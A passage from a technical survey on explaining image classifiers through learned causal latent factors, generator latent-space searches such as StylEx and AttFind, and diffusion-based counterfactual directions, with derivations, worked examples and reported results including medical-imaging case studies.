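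*Learning to Explain* (2025) trains readable surrogates that use typical example sentences, called prototypes, to predict how a language model will classify a text. It evaluates the surrogates on four open models by their agreement with the model's answers and by tests such as whether removing the most important sentence changes the answer.

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) uses rules to summarise how a language model judges whether text is harmful. The rules were highly faithful to the model's judgements, but participants in a user study struggled to understand them. Participants rated the rules as significantly more useful than a baseline explanation, but understood the model only marginally better with the rules than with the baseline.

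## Learning latent factors that change the output

Pixels make poor features for a readable surrogate, so O'Shaughnessy and colleagues learn new features for the explanation. They keep the classifier fixed and train a variational autoencoder on the kind of images the classifier receives. The autoencoder has $K$ causal factors, $\alpha$, that should change the classifier's output, and $L$ other factors, $\beta$, that represent the rest of the image.

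### The training objective

Training searches for the generator $g$ that maximises

$$\mathcal{C}(\alpha, Y) + \lambda \cdot \mathcal{D}\big(p(g(\alpha,\beta)),\, p(X)\big).$$

The first term measures the causal influence of $\alpha$ on the classifier's output $Y$. The second, $\mathcal{D}$, measures how closely the generated images match the distribution of real ones, $p(X)$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In a variational autoencoder, $\mathcal{D}$ is the usual training objective. Without $\mathcal{D}$, the generator could increase the causal influence by producing images unlike any in the data. Because $Y$ is the classifier's output and not the true label, the factors also reflect the classifier's mistakes.

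On handwritten digits, each training step estimated $\mathcal{C}$ by drawing 100 random values of $\alpha$ and, for each, 25 random values of $\beta$. The decoder turned these 2,500 pairs into images, and the classifier returned class probabilities for each image. Averaging these probabilities over the 25 images that share a value of $\alpha$ gives the class probabilities for that value. The more these averages differ between values of $\alpha$, the larger the influence.

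Training also requires calculating how a small change in the decoder's weights would alter those probabilities, so the method needs the classifier's gradients. Random forests are unsuitable because their outputs change only in jumps, making the gradient zero almost everywhere.

### Information flow

The measure of influence is information flow, which Ay and Polani introduced in 2008. It is based on interventions. The notation $do(\alpha)$ means fixing $\alpha$ at a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it. The information flow from $\alpha$ to $Y$ is

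$$I(\alpha \to Y) = \int p(\alpha) \sum_y p(y \mid do(\alpha)) \log \frac{p(y \mid do(\alpha))}{\int p(\alpha')\, p(y \mid do(\alpha'))\, d\alpha'}\, d\alpha.$$

The fraction compares the probability of class $y$ after one intervention with its average over all interventions. If no intervention changes the output, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm and the flow are both 0. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues rejected two simpler measures, the average causal effect and the analysis of variance, because they respond only to changes in means and variances and can miss more complicated effects.

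Information flow is normally hard to calculate, but here it equals mutual information, an ordinary statistical quantity. The argument starts from an assumed causal graph in which $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine the image $x$, and the image determines $Y$. Nothing determines $\alpha$ or $\beta$, and the two are independent. An intervention on $\alpha$ leaves the distribution of $\beta$ unchanged, so

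$$p(y \mid do(\alpha)) = \iint p(y \mid x)\, p(x \mid \alpha, \beta)\, p(\beta)\, dx\, d\beta.$$

Observing a value of $\alpha$ is different in general, because it may also carry information about $\beta$:

$$p(y \mid \alpha) = \iint p(y \mid x)\, p(x \mid \alpha, \beta)\, p(\beta \mid \alpha)\, dx\, d\beta.$$

If the factors are independent, $p(\beta \mid \alpha) = p(\beta)$ and the two expressions are equal. Every $do(\alpha)$ in the definition can then become a plain $\alpha$. The denominator becomes the overall probability $p(y)$, which leaves

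$$I(\alpha \to Y) = \int p(\alpha) \sum_y p(y \mid \alpha) \log \frac{p(y \mid \alpha)}{p(y)}\, d\alpha = H(Y) - H(Y \mid \alpha).$$

This is the mutual information $I(\alpha; Y)$. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about the classifier's output, and $H(Y \mid \alpha)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once $\alpha$ is known. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a classifier outputs "red" with probability 0.9 for red objects and 0.1 for blue ones, whatever their shape, and half the objects are red. Before the colour is known, the uncertainty about the output is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. Knowing the colour reduces it to 0.33, so colour has an influence of 0.37 nats. If shape and colour are independent, knowing the shape doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

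Suppose that half the objects are round, and that 90% of the round objects but only 10% of the square ones are red. The classifier outputs "red" for a round object with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, and the mutual information between shape and output rises to 0.22 nats. But making a square object round without changing its colour would not affect the output, so the information flow from shape is still zero.

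O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that the causal reading depends on their modelling decisions and that mutual information is "in general a correlational, not causal, metric". For generated images, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are independent because training draws them separately. In real images, aspects such as shape and colour may be correlated. A generator with independent factors must then either merge the correlated aspects into one factor or produce combinations that are rare in the data.

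### A linear classifier and an "and" classifier

Two small examples show what the objective does. Both use data from a standard bell-shaped distribution centred on zero and a linear generator,

$$x = w_\alpha \alpha + w_\beta \beta + \varepsilon,$$

where $w_\alpha$ and $w_\beta$ are the directions in which the factors move a point, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\gamma$.

The linear classifier answers 1 with probability $\Phi(a \cdot x)$. Here $a$ is the normal of the decision boundary, meaning the direction at right angles to it, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Averaging over $\beta$ and the noise gives

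$$p(Y = 1 \mid \alpha) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha\, (a \cdot w_\alpha)}{\sqrt{1 + (a \cdot w_\beta)^2 + \gamma \lVert a \rVert^2}}\right).$$

The data are symmetric about the boundary, so $H(Y)$ is $\log 2$ for any choice of directions. The influence is therefore largest when $H(Y \mid \alpha)$ is smallest, which happens when the fraction is as far from zero as possible. The numerator is largest when $w_\alpha$ is parallel to $a$, and the denominator is smallest when $w_\beta$ is perpendicular to $a$. The causal factor thus moves points straight across the boundary, and the other factor moves them along it.

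For example, let $a$ have length 2, let $w_\alpha$ and $w_\beta$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and ignore the noise. If $w_\alpha$ is parallel to $a$, setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the answer 1 with probability 98%. The probability falls to 79% if $w_\alpha$ is at 45 degrees to $a$, and to 50% at 90 degrees, where $\alpha$ has no effect. Any two perpendicular vectors of length 1 reproduce the data equally well, so the two terms of the objective don't conflict, and the solution is the same for every positive $\lambda$.

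The "and" classifier has two boundaries at right angles, with normals $a_1$ and $a_2$. It gives a point a high probability of class 1 only when the point is on the positive side of both. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues explained it with two causal factors and no others. With a small $\lambda$, both factors pointed the same way, along the diagonal between $a_1$ and $a_2$. With a larger $\lambda$, they moved away from the diagonal in opposite directions.

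A calculation for a classifier with sharp boundaries, again ignoring the noise, shows why. A quarter of the real data satisfies both conditions, so the output's entropy is 0.56 nats, and no factor can have more influence than that on real data. If both factors point along the diagonal, every generated point lies on that line and half of them satisfy both conditions. The entropy rises to 0.69 nats, and $\alpha$ completely determines the output. The generator has increased the measured influence by replacing the real data with a different population.

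The value of $\lambda$ therefore has to be large enough to keep the generated data realistic, but not so large that the causal term stops affecting the solution. But a larger $\lambda$ does not guarantee that each factor matches one condition, because once the two directions are at right angles and equally long, rotating the pair leaves both terms of the objective unchanged. The factors could follow $a_1$ and $a_2$, or each could mix the two.

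### Choosing the number of factors

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues choose $K$, $L$ and $\lambda$ by treating the problem as one of maximising influence without letting the fit to the data fall too far. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train with no causal factors and only the data term, adding $\beta$ factors until the fit stops improving.
2. Turn one $\beta$ factor into a causal factor, then raise $\lambda$ until the fit is close to its level in step 1.
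3. Repeat step 2 until the causal influence stops rising, and keep the settings from just before it levelled off.

Each conversion changes the balance between the two terms, so $\lambda$ needs adjusting each time. The value of $\lambda$ means little by itself. With two classes, the causal influence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, while the data term normally sums contributions from every pixel, so even a small $\lambda$ can give the data term considerable weight.

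The size of the autoencoder matters too. On images of clothing, an encoder and decoder with 8 filters per layer had too few weights to both fit the data well and learn a causal factor with a large influence on the classifier. The factor still changed the classifier's answer, but the generated images only loosely resembled the training data. With 64 filters per layer and about 27 times as many weights, the generated images looked realistic.

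### Experiments on digits and clothing

The classifiers in the experiments were small convolutional networks, and all the images were greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels.

| Classes | Classifier's test accuracy | Causal factors | Other factors | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits 3 and 8 | 99.6% | 1 | 7 | 0.05 |
| MNIST digits 1, 4 and 9 | 99.6% | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST T-shirts/tops, dresses and coats | 95.2% | 2 | 4 | 0.05 |

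Moving along the causal factor opened or closed the loops that distinguish a 3 from an 8, and the classifier's answer changed accordingly. The other seven factors changed features such as thickness and slant without affecting the answer. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compared these traversals with maps from LIME and three other methods that highlight important pixels. A pixel on the left edge of an 8 may matter because it closes a loop, but the digit's thickness and rotation affect the same pixel. Traversing two factors separately distinguishes these effects, which highlighting the pixel can't do.

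For the digits 1, 4 and 9, changing one causal factor in small steps gradually closed the left branch of a 4 into the loop of a 9 while the stem stayed in place.

In a numerical test on the clothing images, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues encoded each validation image, replaced one latent number with a random draw, decoded the result and gave it to the classifier. Randomising a causal factor reduced accuracy significantly, while randomising any of the others had a negligible effect. They show the sizes of these changes only in a chart. Training should produce this contrast, since its objective directly increases the influence of the causal factors. The test confirms that training succeeded and that the result holds on validation images, but not that the two causal factors are the most natural description of the classifier.

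The causal influence in this experiment reached 1.03 nats, out of a maximum of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ for three classes. Knowing the causal factors therefore left at most 0.07 nats, or about 0.10 bits, of uncertainty about the classifier's answer. For small errors, the best guess is wrong at a rate of at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits, which here is 5%. The best predictor given only the two causal factors would thus match the classifier at least 95% of the time.

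O'Shaughnessy and colleagues treat this as a certificate that the autoencoder is large enough. It resembles a fidelity score but applies to generated images, so the guarantee may not carry over to real images if the generator distorts the data, as in the "and" example. The guarantee is also about the best possible statistical prediction from two numbers, and a person looking at the traversals may do much worse.

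The choice of data also limits the explanation. The autoencoder need not be trained on the classifier's own training data, but the factors can only describe variation in the images it was trained on. If a clothing classifier relied on colour, factors learned from greyscale images would not reveal it. For detailed photographs, the method would need a much stronger generator, such as the one used in the 2021 method StylEx.

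### Concepts inside the network

Two years earlier, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) also built causal explanations from learned factors, in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*. They placed the autoencoders inside the classifier, so their method needs access to its hidden layers. For each network, they trained three or four autoencoders at different depths. Each autoencoder compresses one layer's activations into a set of "concept images", each showing where in the picture a learned feature appears.

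The activations $a$ pass through the encoder $c$ and the decoder $d$, and $r$ stands for the rest of the network. Two of the training losses are

$$L_{\text{shallow}} = \lVert d(c(a)) - a \rVert_1, \qquad L_{\text{deep}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(r(a)\,\|\,r(d(c(a)))\big).$$

The shallow loss penalises any change to the activations, while the deep loss, which has a much larger weight, penalises only changes that affect the class probabilities. The autoencoder can therefore alter the activations slightly to make the concepts simpler, as long as the classifier's answer stays the same. A third loss favours concept images that are smooth, mostly empty and independent of one another. Harradon and colleagues adjusted the weights of these losses until the results looked reasonable.

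They then ran images through the network and set each concept image to zero with a probability of 0.1, recording the effect on later concepts and on the output. To keep the calculation manageable, they averaged each concept image into one number and sorted the numbers into two bins, roughly "low" and "high". They used a Bayesian network, a graph of conditional probabilities, to model how the concepts at each depth depend on those at the previous depth. They then used this graph to calculate each concept's expected causal effect, which is the average difference between an output's probability when the concept is fixed and its probability without intervention.

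On a network that detects pedestrians, the strongest concept had an effect of 0.175. A concept that seemed to mark a person's outline had an effect of 0.097, and one that seemed to mark feet had an effect of only 0.0007, so visible feet may matter little to this detector. The names "outline" and "feet" are human interpretations, which a person makes by looking at a concept's map next to the dataset images with the most similar maps.

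This method worked on larger networks, including a bird species classifier, and more detailed photographs than the 2020 experiments used. It shows where a concept occurs in a picture, but not what the picture would look like without it. Setting a concept to zero might also produce activations that no real photograph could cause. Harradon and colleagues expected the autoencoder to preserve the usual correlations between activations, but reported no test of this.

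### Later versions of the objective

*Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* (Tran, Akimoto and colleagues, 2021) applies the 2020 method to a harder task, a classifier for the letters A to F. The autoencoder had ten factors, three of them causal. Decreasing the most influential factor turned one D into a B by adding a middle stroke, but turned another D into a C. Increasing it in an A or a B changed the middle stroke but also the shape of the right stroke, a variation that doesn't affect the class. The factor had a large influence, as the objective requires, but no single description fit all its effects.

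Tran and colleagues kept the causal term but applied it to on-off switches. Each concept $i$ has a switch $\gamma_i$, equal to 0 or 1, and a continuous number $\alpha_i$ that describes how the concept looks when it is present. The decoder receives their product, $\gamma_i\alpha_i$. Training increases the influence of the switches only, so features such as stroke length can vary without changing the class. A further penalty favours switches that change few pixels and either add ink or remove it, but not both.

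With three switches, the method found a bottom stroke, a middle stroke and a right stroke. The classifier recognises an E because it has a bottom stroke (without it, the letter would be an F), has a middle stroke (otherwise a C) and lacks a right stroke (otherwise a B). Without the extra penalty, training on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 produced a switch that replaced a 4, 7 or 9 with a 1. That switch had a large influence but didn't show which part of the digit mattered. The penalty also builds in the assumption that classes differ by strokes, but unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without some assumption.

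Their experiments also support the concern about assuming independent factors. The middle and bottom strokes of an E tend to occur together, so Tran and colleagues estimated from the data how often each combination of switches occurs and used these frequencies in the causal term. When they assumed independent switches instead, some of the ten runs on digits had high mutual information even though flipping the switches on real images rarely changed the class.

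Lin, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *OrphicX*, adapted the objective to graph neural networks, which classify objects such as molecules from their atoms and bonds. The latent factors generate the bonds, but the classifier also receives the attributes of each atom. These attributes are related to the bonds and affect the answer directly, so they are a confounder, a common cause that can create a misleading correlation. Information flow no longer equals mutual information. Lin and colleagues therefore calculate the effect of the causal factors $Z_c$ by averaging over the attributes $X$ in their overall proportions:

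$$p(y \mid do(Z_c)) = \sum_X p(y \mid Z_c, X)\, p(X).$$

Plain conditioning would use $p(X \mid Z_c)$ instead. OrphicX also adds a term that limits the explanation to a few bonds and another that keeps the classifier's output on those bonds close to its output on the whole molecule. Like the original method, it needs gradients.

On a dataset of molecules that may cause mutations, they added random noise to the latent factors and measured the classifier's accuracy, which started at 0.935. The strongest noise reduced it to 0.826 when added to the causal factors, but only to 0.926 when added to the others. When they removed the causal term from training, the influence spread across all the factors, which suggests that the objective created the separation.

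### Named concepts and other measures of influence

Several newer methods also aim to separate what affects the classifier from what does not, but by other means. *DiConStruct* (2024) combines this aim with distillation. Its surrogate reproduces a classifier's score through a causal graph of concepts, in which one concept may affect another. The approximation requires the graph's concepts to account fully for the classifier's behaviour, so a missing concept could make the explanation wrong.

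*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) also starts from named concepts and a causal model that connects them. A generator combines the concepts with leftover factors, whose role is similar to that of $\beta$. The framework measures influence by the probability of sufficiency. For a smile, this is the probability that adding one would produce a given answer, among unsmiling faces that did not receive that answer. This measure is easier to put into words than a number of nats and can allow for concepts that affect each other, but someone has to choose the concepts and justify the causal model.

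When the causes of a correlation are unknown, Sani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, learn a graph that allows for unmeasured confounders. The graph can distinguish features that influence a model's predictions from features that are only associated with them. The 2020 method makes this distinction by assuming independence.

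*LeapFactual* (2025) makes a split much like the one between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but without maximising information flow. It trains a reversible transformation of an image's latent numbers, with the classifier's predicted class as an extra input. Running the transformation backwards removes information about the class and leaves a residual, to which the forward direction adds class information back. Supplying a different class in the forward direction produces a counterfactual.

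*OCCAM* (2026) needs only queries to the classifier, not gradients, so it can examine classifiers that the 2020 method cannot. It proposes concepts that may be present in an image, removes them one at a time and records how the classifier's scores change. Combining these changes over many images gives a global map of which concepts affect which classes, but a feature that is never proposed as a concept will be missing from the map.

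## Searching an image generator for attributes the classifier uses

Unlike the small autoencoders of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, a generator that can produce detailed photographs may have thousands of latent numbers, most of them irrelevant to a given classifier. Researchers therefore search the generator's latent space for the few directions that change the classifier's output.

### One direction for one score

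Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, wanted to see what makes a photograph memorable. They used MemNet, a network that predicts how well people will remember an image, and BigGAN, a finished generator that draws objects of many classes. They left both networks unchanged and learned a single latent direction $\theta$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{z,y,\alpha}\Big[\big(A(G(z+\alpha\theta,\,y)) - (A(G(z,y))+\alpha)\big)^2\Big].$$

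Here $G(z,y)$ is the image of class $y$ that BigGAN generates from the latent numbers $z$, and $A$ is MemNet's score. A step of size $\alpha$ along $\theta$ should raise the score by $\alpha$ for any starting image. The method needs gradients of the score, and it works only on generated images because BigGAN has no encoder.

On new generated images, MemNet's score rose by 0.68 for each unit of $\alpha$, compared with an ideal of 1. As the score rose, objects became larger, rounder and more central, backgrounds became simpler, and colours became brighter and redder. Because all these features changed together, the traversals could not show which of them had raised the score.

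Goetschalckx and colleagues also tested the images on people, who watched a long series and pressed a key whenever an image was repeated. Each increase of 0.1 in $\alpha$ raised the log odds of recognising a repeated image by 0.19, so moving from the least to the most memorable version ($\alpha$ from −0.2 to 0.2) roughly doubled the odds. To isolate one feature, they trained a second direction only to enlarge the object. Enlarged objects were also easier to remember, but judging by the images, the MemNet direction seemed to do more than enlarge them. Testing every feature this way would require a separate detector for each, and someone would have to think of the feature first.

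*Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties* (2022) learns several directions for the same score. It reports steeper increases than GANalyze for memorability (0.901 against 0.522), positive emotion (1.017 against 0.28) and aesthetics (0.615 against 0.268). However, Goetschalckx and colleagues had reported 0.72 for GANalyze on aesthetics, above the new method's 0.615, so the size of the improvement may depend on the test conditions.

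### StyleSpace

StyleGAN2, a widely used adversarial generator, builds an image in layers. Each layer contains many feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record where a learned pattern appears. The random input $z$ first becomes an intermediate list $w$ of 512 numbers. In each layer, weighted sums of these numbers then give the style parameters,

$$s = Aw + b,$$

where $A$ and $b$ are learned. Each style parameter scales one feature map. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, call the space of all these parameters StyleSpace. For images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels it has 9,088 coordinates, of which 3,040 affect only the conversion of feature maps into colours.

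Changing one coordinate of $w$ generally changes style parameters throughout the network, and with them several aspects of the image, whereas changing one coordinate of $s$ rescales a single feature map. If that map represents only the earring in a portrait, only the earring changes. Training does not require feature maps to specialise in this way, and Wu and colleagues were surprised by how often they did.

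To measure the difference, they generated 500,000 faces and used classifiers to label attributes such as grey hair and smiling. They then scored each latent space from 0 to 1 on disentanglement, which is high if each coordinate affects at most one attribute. StyleSpace scored 0.75, compared with 0.54 for $w$ and 0.31 for $z$. On completeness, which is high if a single coordinate controls each attribute, the scores were 0.87, 0.57 and 0.21.

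Wu and colleagues also looked for coordinates that control a particular attribute. They compared the style parameters of example images with the average over all generated images and ranked the coordinates by how consistently they differed. Often 10 to 30 examples were enough. Of 26 facial attributes, 16 had at least one coordinate that controlled only that attribute. The other ten, including "young" and "chubby", had none, probably because they combine several visible changes.

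This search finds coordinates that differ between groups of images, but a classifier may not respond when those coordinates change. The generator may also leave out details that the classifier uses, because the generator is trained without the classifier.

### Training StyleGAN2 to explain a classifier

StylEx, which Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Explaining in Style*, adds the classifier to StyleGAN2's training. An encoder $E$ turns a real image $x$ into latent numbers. The generator $G$ receives these numbers together with the classifier's output, $C(x)$, and regenerates the image:

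$$x' = G(E(x), C(x)).$$

The encoder lets users explain the classifier's answers on their own photographs, which GANalyze could not do. The generator calculates its style parameters partly from the classifier's output, $C(x)$, so more of these parameters should represent attributes that matter to the classifier.

The classifier stays fixed, while the encoder, the generator and a discriminator train together. The total loss is

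$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{reg}} + L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{cls}}.$$

- $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the usual adversarial loss, which rewards realistic images.
- $L_{\text{reg}}$ is a standard StyleGAN2 penalty that makes the image change at an even rate as the latent numbers change.
- $L_{\text{rec}}$ measures how much the regenerated image differs from the original. It adds the difference in pixels, $\lVert x'-x\rVert_1$, a measure of perceived difference called LPIPS, and the difference between the two encodings, $\lVert E(x')-E(x)\rVert_1$.
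- $L_{\text{cls}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big)$ is the divergence between the classifier's outputs on the regenerated and original images.

Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a retina a 90% probability of disease. If it gives the regenerated image 85%, $L_{\text{cls}}$ is about 0.01. If the generator leaves out a few small spots that indicate the disease and the probability falls to 10%, $L_{\text{cls}}$ is 1.76. The missing spots may cover so few pixels that $L_{\text{rec}}$ hardly changes, so without $L_{\text{cls}}$, training would do little to make the generator reproduce them.

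### How AttFind chooses attributes

After training, an algorithm called AttFind searches StyleSpace for coordinates that shift the classifier's output towards a chosen class. It starts with images that the classifier assigns to another class. For every image, it raises and then lowers each coordinate by a fixed amount and records the change in the classifier's raw score for the chosen class. It selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average change. It then removes the images on which that change exceeded a threshold, because one attribute is enough to explain them, and repeats the search on the rest.

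In an invented example, the chosen class is "dog" and the classifier answers "cat" for all four images. The table shows how much the score for "dog" rises when each coordinate changes in its better direction. The threshold is 1, and the user wants two attributes.

| Image | Coordinate 1 (ears droop) | Coordinate 2 (mouth opens) | Coordinate 3 (eyes change shape) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
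| B | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average, all images | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average, C and D only | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Coordinate 1 has the highest average, so AttFind selects it and removes images A and B. On the remaining images, coordinate 2 averages 0.9 and coordinate 3 only 0.1, so AttFind selects coordinate 2 and removes image C. If it had kept all four images, it would have selected coordinate 3, which affects the same two images as coordinate 1. Removing explained images therefore favours attributes that explain different images.

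Image D remains unexplained because neither attribute raises its score by more than 0.4. If D needs an increase of 0.7 to be classified as a dog and the two effects add up, changing both attributes is enough. For single images, StylEx can therefore combine attributes, adding the most influential remaining one at each step until the classification changes. It can also show the strongest attributes separately.

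AttFind ignores a coordinate if increasing it and decreasing it both raise the classifier's average score. If drooping the ears and raising them both made the classifier more likely to output "dog", the coordinate might just be distorting the image.

The search needs only the classifier's outputs, but training StylEx's generator with $L_{\text{cls}}$ requires gradients. The search can also require a lot of computation. With 9,088 coordinates, trying both directions on 100 images means generating about 1.8 million images.

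### How many decisions ten attributes can change

Lang and colleagues tested whether changing up to ten attributes could reverse the classifier's answer on 1,000 random images in each domain. They compared StylEx with two alternatives that used a standard StyleGAN2, trained without the classifier. One chose coordinates with AttFind and the other with Wu and colleagues' method. The table shows the share of images whose classification changed.

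| Classifier | StylEx | AttFind, standard generator | Wu and colleagues' selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats and dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

On the retinal photographs, the classifier detected diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. When trained without the classifier's signal, the generator produced only retinas that the classifier classified as healthy. AttFind could not find a coordinate for the signs of disease because the generator could not produce them. Including the classifier in training raised the share from 0% to 100%.

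On faces, training the generator with the classifier made almost no difference, because a standard generator already draws glasses, beards and other features that these classifiers use. The improvement over Wu and colleagues' selection method came almost entirely from AttFind. On leaves, where the signs of disease are small and local, both AttFind and training with the classifier mattered.

Changing ten attributes changed only a quarter of the classifier's answers, because cats and dogs differ in so many ways. Lang and colleagues needed 40 attributes to change 94%. An explanation with 40 attributes covers most of the classifier's decisions but is much harder to take in. Surrogates involve the same trade-off between fidelity and size.

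### Whether people recognise the attributes

In a user study, Lang and colleagues showed participants two animations of one attribute changing in different images, then asked them which of two further animations showed the same attribute. Guessing would have scored 0.5. For the six strongest attributes of the perceived-gender classifier, the share of correct answers was 0.96 with StylEx and 0.783 with Wu and colleagues' selection. The shares were 0.983 and 0.85 for perceived age, and 0.933 and 0.65 for cats and dogs. For leaves they were almost equal, at 0.916 and 0.91.

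Other participants described each attribute in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the strongest attribute of the age classifier. The descriptions had a word in common for all but one of the StylEx attributes, but for fewer than half of the attributes from the other method.

Both tasks measure whether an attribute looks the same from image to image and differs from the others, but such an attribute can still have little effect on the classifier. In the leaf results, people recognised the attributes selected by Wu and colleagues' method 91% of the time, but changing those attributes reversed only 14.6% of the classifier's answers. Participants also never had to predict the classifier's answer for a new photograph, so the study does not show how well StylEx helped them understand the classifier.

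### Medical images and expert reviewers

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied StylEx to eight classifiers for retinal photographs, photographs of the outer eye and chest X-rays. They kept the attributes that most often changed the classifier's predicted probability by more than 0.15. A panel of clinicians, social scientists and machine-learning engineers then discussed what each attribute showed and why the classifier might respond to it.

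Lang and colleagues aimed for an AUC above roughly 0.8, to be sure that each classifier had learned something relevant. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It was 0.97 for abnormal chest X-rays, but only about 0.70 for poorly controlled blood sugar and 0.71 for smoking.

Some attributes matched known medical signs, including spoke-shaped opacities for cataracts, widened retinal veins for smoking and an enlarged left side of the heart for abnormal X-rays. These matches are useful controls, because a search that missed known signs would be hard to trust on less familiar tasks.

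Other attributes probably reflected the way the data were collected:

- Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin. The same change raised the predicted probability that the patient was female, and low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age. The panel concluded that the classifier was probably using makeup as a clue to the patient's sex.
- The exposure of a chest X-ray affected the prediction that it was abnormal, although the paper is inconsistent about whether darker or lighter images had this effect. Hospitals often X-ray sicker patients in bed with portable machines, whose images vary more in exposure.
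- A pale ring around the cornea, which is more common in older people, lowered the predicted probability of poorly controlled blood sugar. This was surprising because blood sugar tends to rise with age. The images came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained may have been unusually healthy.

A heatmap over the eyelid would have shown that the region mattered, but not that the classifier responded to eyeliner. The panel still had to explain why an attribute affected the classifier. In a 2024 article with the same title, Lang and Cole-Lewis describe a check on one such explanation. The position of the collarbones had affected a classifier that predicted patients' race from X-rays, and the panel suspected the classifier was picking up the angle of the image. The dataset's racial makeup did differ between the two standard angles,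 in the direction the attribute implied.

A few attributes suggested new medical hypotheses. Paler eyelid margins raised the predicted probability of poorly controlled blood sugar, perhaps because people with diabetes more often have disease of the oil glands there. The experts could not interpret some other attributes, even when the animations made the change clearly visible. Lang and colleagues warn that the method was not designed to establish causes in patients. It shows what the classifier responds to in generated images, but eyelid colour might have no direct connection with diabetes.

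StylEx works best on images with a standard layout, such as X-rays. Lang and colleagues expect it to struggle with photographs of skin conditions, where the background, angle and lighting vary widely. Training a generator for each new classifier also takes a lot of data and computing power.

### Using an existing generator

Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, avoid retraining by using an existing generator, which need not have been trained on the classifier's data. They train a small network to shift the latent numbers so that a named attribute, such as baldness, increases or decreases. They report two probabilities for each attribute. Necessity is the probability that a face with the attribute and a positive answer would lose that answer if the attribute were removed. Sufficiency is the probability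 that a face without the attribute and with a negative answer would gain a positive one if the attribute were added. These probabilities summarise the classifier over many generated faces, but only for attributes that someone has already labelled, so the method could not discover the effect of eyeliner unless eyeliner was one of them.

Diffusion models have since replaced adversarial networks in much of this work. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to training images, and it generates a new image by starting from noise and removing it in steps. A diffusion autoencoder adds an encoder that compresses an image's main content into a semantic code, typically of 512 numbers. A separate noise map, as large as the image, holds fine details such as individual strands of hair. Changing the code while keeping the noise map fixed edits the content and preserves most of the details.

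Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, use such an autoencoder to find directions that change a classifier's answer across a whole dataset. Their method needs only the classifier's outputs and starts from a single image:

1. Encode the image, make many small random changes to its semantic code $z$, and generate an image from each changed code.
2. Record the classifier's score for each generated image and its perceived distance from the original.
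3. Train a small proxy network to predict both quantities from the code. Its predictions are $p^f(z)$ for the score and $p^s(z)$ for the distance.
4. Calculate the gradient $d_g = \nabla_z\big(p^f(z) + \lambda\, p^s(z)\big)$, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for changing the image too much. Moving against this gradient should lower the classifier's score while keeping the image similar.

The proxy approximates the classifier near one image. Its purpose is to supply the gradient that the classifier does not provide, so it does not need to be readable. To explain other images, the method reuses the same direction, called a g-direction, and tries several step sizes on each image.

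On CelebA-HQ, a set of detailed face photographs, a single g-direction reversed 96.0% of a classifier's answers on age and 97.5% on smiling. An earlier black-box method, based on a much larger diffusion model, reversed 89.9% on age. On chest X-rays, the share of answers reversed was about 90% for fluid around the lungs, cloudy areas and medical devices, but 74.7% for lung lesions and 78.3% for partly collapsed lungs.

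These rates are much higher than most StylEx attributes would reach individually, but the directions are harder to interpret. The same age direction changed the skin and mouth of one woman but mainly the upper lip of two men, perhaps because older men in the dataset more often had moustaches. Sobieski and Biecek also repeated the search from five different starting images. Each of the five directions reversed about 96% of the answers, but they changed the eyes and chin in visibly different ways. A high reversal rate is therefore not enough to identify one correct explanation, just as fidelity was not enough to choose between overdrafts and changes of address in the bank example.

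To obtain more varied explanations, Sobieski and Biecek also calculate the directions in which the proxy's combined prediction curves most strongly. These h-directions are at right angles to one another in the latent space, though this doesn't guarantee that a person would see them as separate attributes. For smiling, the three most effective h-directions reversed 91.4%, 78.1% and 72.7% of the answers, and each altered the cheeks and mouth differently.

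### Separate directions in recent diffusion methods

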